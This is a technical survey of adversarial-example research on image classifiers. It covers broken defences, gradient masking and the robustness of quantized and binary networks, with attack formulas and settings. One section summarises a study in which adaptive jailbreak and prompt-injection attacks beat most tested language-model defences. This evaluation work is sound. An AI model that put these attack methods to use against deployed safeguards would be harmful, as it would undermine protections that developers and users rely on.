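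### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops activations while the network classifies. Its original evaluation used a single step along the gradient computed from one random draw. Such a step may rely on activations that the network drops when it classifies the altered picture.

Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients and also had to stop them from exploding, which happened because the defence divides by numbers very close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at a bound of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

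A randomized network can give the same picture different labels in different runs, so it isn't obvious what should count as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also tried a strict rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs, and still reported less than 10% accuracy at 0.031. If a network labels an altered picture correctly in only 20% of runs, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so the picture would usually count as correctly classified under this rule.

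All these figures came from the faulty re-implementation that Dhillon and Carlini later corrected, so their corrected figure of 0.1% is the one that refutes the defence. When Athalye and colleagues did their work, complete source code was available for only four of the nine ICLR papers. Stochastic activation pruning was not among them, so they had to rebuild the defence from its description, which made such a mistake more likely. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all thirteen defences they examined.

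### k-winners-take-all

Most designers who masked gradients did so by accident. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed doing it deliberately, by keeping only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer. Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence partly because, if it worked, it would contradict the accepted view that masking gradients is a flaw. They attacked the version with the best reported results, which keeps 10% of each layer's outputs.

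Suppose a k-winners-take-all layer with $k = 2$ has outputs of 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50. It passes on 3.00 and 2.01 and sets the others to zero. If an attack makes a tiny change to the picture that raises the third output to 2.02, the layer passes on 3.00 and 2.02 instead. A unit in the next layer that adds the first two outputs and subtracts the third would then drop from 5.01 to 0.98. Without the k-winners-take-all layer, it would have moved only from 3.01 to 2.99. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect this drop, because the layer was setting the third output to zero there, so that output had no effect on the loss.

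In a deep network, such switches happen in many layers at once. Tramèr and colleagues moved away from a picture in a random direction and plotted the gap between the score of the true class and the next highest score. The gap stayed roughly constant except for sudden jumps to new values, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes only the plateau that the picture is on, and a typical PGD step of 2/255, or about 0.8%, is several times larger than the whole range they plotted.

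The designers had run their attacks for 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them from new starting points. At a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reported 13.1% accuracy for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. Some of their attacks minimized the $L_2$ size of the change, although the designers measured accuracy under an $L_\infty$ bound. Those attacks should have been much less effective than attacks built for the $L_\infty$ bound, but the two kinds often gave results within a few points of each other. One likely reason is that the $L_\infty$ attacks weren't working properly either.

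As a check that did not depend on gradients, the designers used transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can be very different inside if they started training from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack with that success rate leaves accuracy above 50%, so it could hardly have disproved a claim of 50.0% even if the true accuracy was zero. Score-based or decision-based attacks would have been a better check because they query the defended network itself, but the designers ran neither.

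Tramèr and colleagues began with PGD, extended to 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then replaced the gradient at a single point with an average over the surrounding area. At each step they drew random noise patterns $\delta_j$ with a standard deviation of 8/255, added each one to the picture and also subtracted it, and averaged the resulting gradients. Apart from a constant factor, which makes no difference when PGD uses only the sign, the formula is

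$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j), y\big) + \nabla_x L\big(f(x-\delta_j), y\big)\Big], \qquad M = 20{,}000.$$

The noisy copies lie on thousands of different plateaus, each with its own set of winning outputs. Averaging over them cancels much of what is specific to any one plateau and leaves the direction in which the loss tends to rise across the whole area. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

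The second result means that the adversarial training would have worked much better without the layer. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples, so the network had little to learn from.

This attack computes 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million per picture, compared with at most 40 per picture in the original tests. The designers could object that few real attackers would do this much computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a network doesn't become more robust when attacks on it take ten times as long. The definition of robust accuracy given at the start supports their position, since it depends only on whether a harmful change exists.

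The effort required helps explain why standard tests miss such weaknesses. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network to 18.50%. If that network was similar to the one Tramèr and colleagues attacked, AutoAttack exposed most of the exaggerated robustness but still gave an estimate about 18 percentage points too high.

### EMPIR

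*EMPIR* is the most relevant of the four to ordinary quantized models, because two of its three members are ordinary quantized networks. The third is a full-precision network. Earlier researchers had reported that low-precision networks resist attack better than full-precision ones but make more mistakes on clean images. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) hoped to get both advantages by having the three networks vote. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision networks have 2-bit activations, which can take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One has 4-bit weights and the other 2-bit weights.

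Tramèr and colleagues read Sen and colleagues' code and found that it already estimated gradients through the rounding in the style of BPDA, so the attack avoided the rounding's zero gradient. The majority vote has no gradient either, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class. That group can change from one step to the next, so the attack isn't maximizing a single, fixed loss.

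They tested at a bound of 0.1, about three times the usual one, and used 40 steps for the two iterative attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. Their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| BIM | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD | 10.69% | 13.55% |
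| Average | 11.58% | 26.78% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 15.2 percentage points, which is the difference between EMPIR's and the full-precision network's average accuracy across the four attacks. But an attacker can choose the strongest attack, so EMPIR's accuracy at this bound is at most 13.55%, its score under PGD, the strongest of the four. Against that attack, the gain over the full-precision network was less than three points.

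More than half of the average gain comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, where the evidence is especially weak. This is a minimum-distance attack, and Sen and colleagues list no limit on the size of the change. Given enough time, it should succeed on nearly every image, so 48.51% accuracy mostly suggests that the search stopped too early, at 50 iterations. Tramèr and colleagues, discussing a different ensemble, consider even 1,000 iterations rather low for this attack.

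Another warning sign in the table is that one-step FGSM did more damage to both networks than 40-step BIM. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a symptom of an iterative attack that has got stuck. It appears even for the full-precision network, so the problem may have come partly from the attack settings rather than the quantization.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the averaged probabilities with 100 steps of PGD, which left 1.5% accuracy at a bound of 0.031. Every change allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so accuracy at 0.1 is at most 1.5%, compared with the original 13.55%. They changed both the loss and the number of steps, and did not report how much each contributed.

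They also did not attack the three members separately. Their result shows that the ensemble is weak, but not whether the low-precision networks were any more robust than the full-precision one, which was the idea behind the design. The result also doesn't cover the MNIST and ImageNet (a large set of photographs) versions, for which Sen and colleagues claimed average gains of 42.6 and 10.5 points.

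### Dummy classes

A more recent defence shows that a published figure can still be wrong by a factor of two after a standard test. The defence ends with a step hidden from the attack, although it doesn't use quantization. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) doubles the number of classes, so a ten-class network gets ten extra outputs and "cat", for instance, has a partner called "dummy cat". Adversarial training steers clean pictures of cats mostly towards "cat" and altered ones towards "dummy cat". A final lookup then converts "dummy cat" back into "cat".

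Wang and colleagues argue that standard adversarial training loses accuracy on clean images because it forces clean and altered images into the same class. On CIFAR-10, adding dummy classes to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why AutoAttack did so badly here. Write $z_i$ for the network's score for class $i$, $y$ for the true class and $y+K$ for its dummy partner, where $K$ is the number of real classes. An ordinary attack tries to make any other score higher than $z_y$, and the easiest one to raise is the dummy partner's, because the training encouraged exactly that. Suppose the scores are 4 for the true class, 3 for its partner and 2 for the best wrong class. The attack might change them to 3, 5 and 2. By its own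 measure it has succeeded, but the lookup returns the right answer. A real success requires

$$\max(z_y,\ z_{y+K}) \ <\ \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i.$$

The gradients in this network are usable, so the problem is an inconsistent loss. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a weighted sum of two,

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}(y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

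where $L_{\text{CE}}(i)$ is the cross-entropy loss with class $i$ as the label. Raising the first term pushes the picture away from the true class, and raising the second pushes it away from the dummy partner. The weight $\alpha$ puts most of the effort on whichever of the two currently has the higher score. With $c = 2$, close to the best value in their experiments, the true class gets 88% of the weight when the scores are 4 and 3. If the scores then change to 3 and 5, its share falls to about 2%, and the attack turns on the dummy class.

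This attack reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. It reduced accuracy to 32.01% after 100 steps, and to 29.52% in a longer version that also aims at particular wrong classes. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other kinds of adversarial training, MART and consistency training, and with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows their results for the longer attack next to the AutoAttack figures that Wang and colleagues reported.

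| Dataset and training | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

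In every row, the network with dummy classes scores lower than the one without them. The two figures come from different attacks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the apparent gain is gone. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because a chart in the same paper gives different figures for what should be the first row, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the new attack. The drop is about 30 points either way.

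The new attack uses knowledge of which dummy class belongs to which real class. Strictly speaking, this puts it outside Wang and colleagues' threat model, which lets the attacker see the weights and all the outputs but keeps the pairing secret. The secret offers little protection, however. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could infer the pairs by querying the network. Their training method should make this easy, because the target for a clean picture is 75% the real class and 25% its dummy partner. An attacker could probably identify all ten pairs from the two highest outputs for a few clean pictures of each class.

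Wang and colleagues also considered attackers who might try to avoid the dummy partner. They ran ten steps of PGD towards one randomly chosen wrong class, found about 70% accuracy, compared with 65.10% under ordinary PGD, and concluded that targeted attacks were less dangerous. But they tried only one target class per picture, and that class might have been especially hard to reach. Trying all nine wrong classes and keeping the worst result for each picture gives the attack a much better chance of succeeding.

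### Defences for language models

The same weakness in testing has appeared in work on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce harmful material that its developers want it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email. Most of the original tests used either a fixed list of known attacks or a general search method with a small computing budget, and the majority reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the re-test, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

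The work of Nasr and colleagues shows that researchers in a neighbouring field returned to fixed attack sets years after the image studies had exposed their limits. It does not cover compression, and its success rates measure something different from robust accuracy on images. Testing is also harder for text. PGD takes little compute and often works well on images, but automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

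### Selection, expertise and the scope of a break

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences from 2020 so that each would illustrate a different idea, and if they expected two to fail in the same way, they included only one. Because the sample was not random, their results can't be used to infer what share of such defences could be broken. If it had been random, breaking all thirteen would have implied, with 95% confidence, that the share was at least 79%. They did fix their selection before they knew the results, and they reported every case.

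The 2018 figure of seven out of nine is easier to interpret because it covers all the accepted papers of one type at one conference, though the sample is small and from a single year. Unlike ordinary quantized networks, these nine defences and the thirteen from 2020 were all published as ways of resisting or detecting attacks. A company that quantizes a network to save memory may have made no claim about robustness, and the failure rate among published defences is weak evidence of how vulnerable its network is.

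The attackers were specialists, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four re-evaluations from 2017 to 2025. Their results still count as measurements of robust accuracy, because one allowed change that fools the network is enough, whoever finds it. But the reliance on specialists makes the results weaker evidence about practical risk, since few attackers have the same skill or time. It also makes a failed re-attack hard to interpret, because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works. Mądry's adversarial training survived their 2018 tests, but Croce and Hein later lowered the robust accuracy figure for one of his group's networks by three percentage points.

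Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they had attacked and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the attacks succeeded only because of errors like the one in the first attack on stochastic activation pruning.

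A successful attack refutes the robustness figure reported for a particular network, but the underlying idea may still have some value. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke might improve robustness. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, for example, had learned from a weak attack. A new network trained against BPDA might keep more than 30% accuracy and might even beat adversarial training without the encoding, but confirming this would require a strong attack on the new network.

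## Comparing quantized networks with full-precision ones

The broken defences do not show whether ordinary quantization makes a network easier or harder to fool, so researchers have trained quantized and full-precision versions of the same network on the same data and attacked both. Early results conflicted. Some studies found binary networks far more robust than their full-precision versions, while others found quantized networks less robust. Much of this conflict came from attacks that worked on only one of the two versions.

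### A claim for binary networks

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed that robustness against some attacks is a benefit of binary networks, along with low memory use and speed. They trained small networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping the first layer at full precision and binarizing the weights and activations of the hidden layers. In some binary networks they also multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned number, because binarization makes activations unusually large.

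They attacked the MNIST networks with FGSM, once using each network's own gradients and once using adversarial examples made on a small substitute network. The table gives the accuracy of their largest networks under attack at a perturbation bound of 0.3.

| Network | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned scaling | 16% | 54% |

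In the white-box test, the plain binary network looked far more robust than its full-precision counterpart. But transferred examples were much more effective against it than white-box ones, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Adding learned scaling removed the whole white-box advantage, although the network was still binary. Both binary networks did worse than the full-precision one against transferred examples.

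Galloway and colleagues gave this warning themselves. In one of their plain binary networks, the logits (the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities) were about four times as large as in the other networks. Large logits push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient almost disappears, as in defensive distillation. They also suspected a second kind of masking, caused by the jumps in binary activations, and believed it gave the scaled binary networks an advantage against targeted attacks.

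Their other evidence for robustness came from Carlini and Wagner's attack. After 100 steps, it had reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to zero accuracy, while the largest plain binary network kept 22%. As in the EMPIR tests, the attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change each input, so the 22% mostly reflects the attack's failure to find changes that would cause misclassification.

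A network that drew the binary weights of one layer at random on every forward pass kept 71% accuracy after 100 attack steps and 38% after 1,000. Galloway and colleagues attributed this to the attacker facing a different network at each step. But their attack used a single draw per step instead of averaging over many.

The paper's fairest comparison is between binary and full-precision networks that were both adversarially trained with 40-step PGD. At a perturbation bound of 0.3, the largest scaled binary network had 85.6% accuracy under FGSM, and its full-precision counterpart had 85%. With a quarter as many filters, the figures were 67% and 80.2%. Binarization therefore seemed to reduce robustness in small networks but not in large ones, though one-step FGSM is a weak test.

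### Quantizing weights and activations separately

Galloway and colleagues always binarized weights and activations together. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained separate networks with quantized weights only and with both quantized, at one, two, three and four bits. They left the input layer and the last layer at full precision and ran five attacks. FGSM, BIM and the gradient-free SPSA had a bound of 0.03, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and the gradient-free ZOO looked for small changes without a fixed bound. These are their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10:

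| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

Binarizing only the weights made almost no difference. The fully binary network seemed robust under FGSM and BIM, but SPSA cut its accuracy to 16% within the same perturbation bound.

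BIM's settings probably made the fully binary network look more robust than it was. Bernhard and colleagues used 100 steps of 0.0003, so a pixel can reach the limit of 0.03 only if all 100 steps push it the same way. On a network with erratic gradients, many steps cancel out. The successful BIM examples on the fully binary network had an average $L_2$ size of 1.01, compared with 1.65 for FGSM, which moves nearly every pixel by the full 0.03. An attack with larger steps could have moved pixels closer to the limit.

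On this evidence, the fully binary network could still have some real robustness. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it kept 40% accuracy under the SPSA attack, while its full-precision counterpart kept 1%. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the binary network's accuracy to 6%, but the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.10, more than three times SPSA's limit of 0.03. The 6% result therefore doesn't refute the 40% figure at that limit.

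Networks can be compared by minimum distance even when both have close to zero accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ size of a successful Carlini and Wagner example was 0.58 for the full-precision network, 0.78 for the fully binary network, and between 0.55 and 0.62 for every other quantized network. By this measure, quantization to two or more bits neither improved nor reduced robustness.

On the fully binary network, ZOO failed on most images, but where it succeeded it needed an average change of only 0.10. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that straight-through gradients, which Carlini and Wagner's attack used, differ from the true ones and lead to larger changes than necessary. But ZOO may have succeeded only on images that were already close to being misclassified. The two attacks' averages cover different images, so comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

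### Plain rounding, tanh and defensive quantization

Lin and colleagues also used FGSM but, unlike Galloway and colleagues, found that quantization reduced robustness. They quantized the activations of a large CIFAR-10 network and attacked it at a bound of 8/255. The full-precision network kept 39.3% accuracy, while the quantized versions kept 30.2% at five bits, 19.0% at four and 9.0% at one. The five-bit network had almost the same clean accuracy as the full-precision one, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the gap between them.

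In the same paper, PGD at the same bound reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 1%. At least 38 of the 39.3 points it kept under the single-step attack were therefore due to the weakness of that attack. The experiment shows that one gradient step fools the quantized networks more often, but it provides little evidence about which network would be more robust against a capable attacker.

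Lin and colleagues also re-implemented a defence by Rakin and colleagues that quantizes activations after passing them through tanh, a function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. For comparison, they trained a network with ReLU6, which sets negative values to zero and caps the rest at six. Both quantized networks had two-bit activations, and all three networks had PGD adversarial training. The black-box adversarial examples came from a separately trained network.

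| Network | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, 2-bit | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU6, 2-bit | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network appeared to gain more than 20 points over its counterpart in the white-box test, with a robust accuracy of 71.03%. That figure must be too high, because a white-box attacker can also use the black-box examples, which put the network's robust accuracy at 61.57% at most. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the tanh function. Its slope is only about 0.01 at an input of 3, and a gradient shrinks at each such layer it passes back through. A straight-through estimator provides a usable gradient for the rounding step but leaves these small slopes in place.

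These figures don't establish the tanh network's true robustness. Its bound of 61.57% is still above the full-precision network's 50.51%, but comes from a weaker kind of attack. The ReLU6 network shows no such symptom and scored slightly below its full-precision counterpart in both tests.

Lin and colleagues then proposed their own defence, defensive quantization, which tries to stop perturbations from growing from layer to layer. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and for a network of layers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_l$,

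$$\text{Lip}(f) \leq \prod_{i=1}^{l} \text{Lip}(\phi_i).$$

If each of 28 layers could stretch a distance by a factor of 1.2, the bound for the whole network would be about 165. To keep the factors near 1, the defence adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes each weight matrix $W_i$ towards having perpendicular columns of length 1:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \left\| W_i^{\top} W_i - I \right\|^2.$$

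Under FGSM, the penalty more than closed the gap. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the full-precision network kept 49.1% accuracy and the best quantized one 51.8%, compared with 39.3% for the original full-precision network. The penalty alone accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained. The remaining 2.7 points are the difference between the full-precision network and the best of five bit widths, a comparison that favours quantization. With the smallest penalty tested, only one of the five quantized networks beat the full-precision one.

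PGD is a harder test of the defence. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with one-bit activations in the defended networks:

| Training | FGSM | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with defence | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Adversarial (PGD), with defence | 53% | 50% | 86% |

With ordinary training, the defence failed against a white-box PGD attack of only ten steps. It also lost 14 points against transferred examples, which contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that it consistently improves black-box robustness.

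The six-point gain with adversarial training is more promising. Lin and colleagues computed gradients with a straight-through estimator, so the attack did not simply have a zero gradient. They ruled out masking because the defence also improved accuracy against transferred examples. But both adversarially trained networks kept more than 80% accuracy on those examples, so this test could not have shown that a white-box figure of 50% was too high. The comparison also changes both the penalty and the quantization, so it can't show which of them helped.

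### How scaling the logits restores a gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan investigated why PGD fails on binary networks and found a repair that leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Let $z_i$ be the logit for class $i$. They multiply every logit by the same positive number $\beta$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i(\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the scaled network predicts the same class as the original for every image. An adversarial example for the scaled network is therefore also one for the original.

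The loss does change. With true class $y$, the cross-entropy is

$$L(\beta) = -\log p_y(\beta) = -\beta z_y + \log \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $\beta\,(p_i(\beta) - 1)$ for the true class and $\beta\, p_i(\beta)$ for every other class. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(\beta) = \beta \sum_i \big(p_i(\beta) - y_i\big)\, \nabla_x z_i,$$

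where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets make up the error signal, which says how strongly each logit should influence the attack. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, all of them are close to zero.

If a two-class network gives the true class a logit of 20 and the other class a logit of 0, the wrong class has a probability of $1/(1+e^{20})$, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The error signal is then about $-2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the true class and $+2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the wrong one. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and its error signal becomes zero.

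The other entry stays nonzero, because 32-bit floats can represent very small numbers. The attack still has a gradient, but it is now directed only at raising the wrong class's logit and no longer at lowering the true class's. If the gap between the logits exceeds about 104, the other entry also rounds to zero and no gradient is left.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 20 shrinks to 2. The wrong class's probability becomes $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12. The error signals for the two logits are then −0.12 and +0.12, so both logits influence the gradient again.

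A smaller $\beta$ isn't always better, because with several wrong classes it also makes the attack weight them more equally. Suppose two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ the class with the higher logit gets about 20 times as much weight as the other, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it gets only 1.35 times as much. Nearly half the weight then goes to a class that is much harder to reach.

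Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways of choosing $\beta$. One uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. They set $\beta$ to the inverse of its average singular value, a measure of how much the network stretches small changes. For their binary-weight ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, that average was 35.3, compared with 8.09 for the full-precision twin, which suggests a $\beta$ of about 0.03 for the binary network. To keep the true class's probability at least $\rho$ below 1, they also limit $\beta$ to

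$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho},$$

where $d$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. With ten classes, $\rho = 0.01$ and a gap of 20, the limit is about 0.34.

The other method tries 100 values of $\beta$ for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. Both methods are fast. Making one FGSM example took about 0.015 seconds without either method, 0.016 with the Jacobian method and 0.093 with the search.

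### Results of the scaled attack

Gupta and Ajanthan checked for gradient masking before changing the attack. More steps did not make PGD more effective, and adversarial examples transferred from the full-precision version of the network lowered accuracy more than white-box PGD did. Widening the perturbation bound gave no sign of masking, which they attribute to PGD's random starting point. They then ran PGD with the Jacobian-based scaling on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255.

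| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
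| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The fully binary VGG-16 had 59% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD with 20 restarts, which is more restarts than many papers report. The scaled attack reduced this to almost zero with one start. For three other binary-weight architectures, robust accuracy fell from between 9% and 43% to zero. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, the better of the two scaling methods reduced robust accuracy to 2.33% or less on every binary-weight network.

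Masking was not universal, however. With binary weights and activations, ResNet-50 had only 0.49% accuracy under ordinary PGD, so scaling could hardly lower it further. The severity of masking evidently depends on the architecture as well as the number of bits.

Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the gradients that PGD used. If every pixel has a non-zero gradient, the vector of gradient signs has its maximum length of about 55.4, the square root of 3,072. The full-precision ResNet-18 was at that maximum, while the binary-weight version averaged 43.9. If gradients vanish for whole images at a time, about a fifth of the images had no gradient. Scaling brought the average back to the maximum. The fully binary version was at the maximum even before scaling, so its gradients were present but misleading.

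A PGD loss based on differences between logits is an alternative to scaling. It avoids the saturated softmax and also reduced the binary-weight ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.41%. Both were less effective on the fully binary ResNet-18, where accuracy was 4.57% under the difference loss and 21.45% under Square Attack. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a search based on integer programming, but Gupta and Ajanthan's attack changed more predictions in a comparison on a small MNIST network.

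Gupta and Ajanthan's binary-weight results seem to conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, who found that binarizing only the weights had no effect on attacks. A likely reason is that Bernhard and colleagues kept the last layer at full precision, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer. A last layer whose weights are all +1 or −1 cannot shrink its outputs by using small weights, so we should expect large logits.

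The exception Gupta and Ajanthan found on ImageNet supports this explanation. Fully binarized networks perform poorly on ImageNet, so designers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the layers between them. In Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments, such networks showed no masking, and ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded completely. Galloway and colleagues had also found that a single small learned scaling factor removed binary networks' advantage against white-box attacks. Much of the apparent robustness of binary networks therefore seems to come from the size of their logits.

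Once the attacks work, nearly every network without adversarial training has close to zero accuracy at 8/255, whatever its precision, which leaves no room for a difference between a quantized network and its full-precision counterpart. Adversarially trained networks are more informative because they keep some accuracy under strong attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan used seven-step PGD to train a full-precision ResNet-18 and three binary-weight versions, each binarized by a different method.

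| Network | PGD | PGD, β fixed at 0.1 | Brendel and Bethge's attack | Better scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 48.73% | 61.27% | 48.43% | 47.17% |
| Binary, BinaryConnect | 41.29% | 54.24% | 40.14% | 39.34% |
| Binary, GD-tanh | 42.77% | 56.78% | 42.94% | 42.14% |
| Binary, MD-tanh-S | 41.34% | 54.22% | 40.69% | 40.67% |

The binary networks scored five to eight points below their full-precision counterpart under the stronger scaled attack, and also scored lower under every other attack in the table. Ordinary PGD, the scaled attacks and the much slower Brendel and Bethge attack give results within about two points of each other, so there is little sign of gradient masking. This is the best evidence that binarization can reduce robustness. However, Gupta and Ajanthan do not report clean accuracies alongside these figures, and a binary network that makes more mistakes on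 unaltered images would also score lower here.

The second column shows that a repair that works on one network can weaken the attack on another. Fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 weakened PGD by 12 to 14 points on all four networks. Adversarially trained networks make less confident predictions, so the error signal was already large, and the low $\beta$ probably spread the attack over too many wrong classes.

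Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary networks. They expect networks with more bits to have the same weakness if they also pass gradients back poorly, but did not test this. Their method also can't create a gradient in directions where the Jacobian is zero.

### Do attacks transfer between precisions?

An attacker may know the full-precision network but not how a manufacturer quantized it for a device. The obvious attack is to transfer adversarial examples from the original network, but researchers disagree about how well this works.

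Bernhard and colleagues report that adversarial examples transfer poorly from full-precision to quantized networks. On CIFAR-10, BIM examples made on the full-precision network reduced that network's accuracy to 7%, but networks with two to four bits for weights and activations kept 26% to 38% accuracy, and the fully binary one kept 64%. They suggest that rounding sometimes removes the perturbation. They also found that the gradients of networks with different precisions were nearly perpendicular.

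*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) claims that adversarial examples crafted on a full-precision substitute often succeed more on quantized networks than on full-precision ones. It argues that the substitute's smooth gradients point in roughly the same direction as the quantized network's. The paper's experiments are on language models, so it adds no new measurements for images.

The two positions partly concern different questions. Bernhard and colleagues compare the quantized network with the network they used to make the adversarial examples, which are likely to fool any other network less often. A better test of the 2026 claim would compare the quantized network with a second full-precision network, trained separately. Bernhard and colleagues' tables include no such network, so the examples may transfer less well because of separate training rather than rounding.

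Galloway and colleagues and Lin and colleagues attacked both quantized and full-precision networks with adversarial examples made on a separate substitute model. In Galloway and colleagues' MNIST tests, transferred FGSM left the plain binary networks with 39% to 55% accuracy and the full-precision ones with 73% to 79%. After PGD adversarial training, the largest full-precision and scaled binary networks had almost the same accuracy, at 96.7% and 96.4%. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of activation functions, black-box examples reduced accuracy from its clean level by 17.9 points for the full-precision network, 19.5 for the quantized ReLU6 network and 20.0 for the quantized tanh network. These results favour the claim that quantized networks are at least as vulnerable to transfer attacks, but the difference is large only for binary networks without adversarial training.

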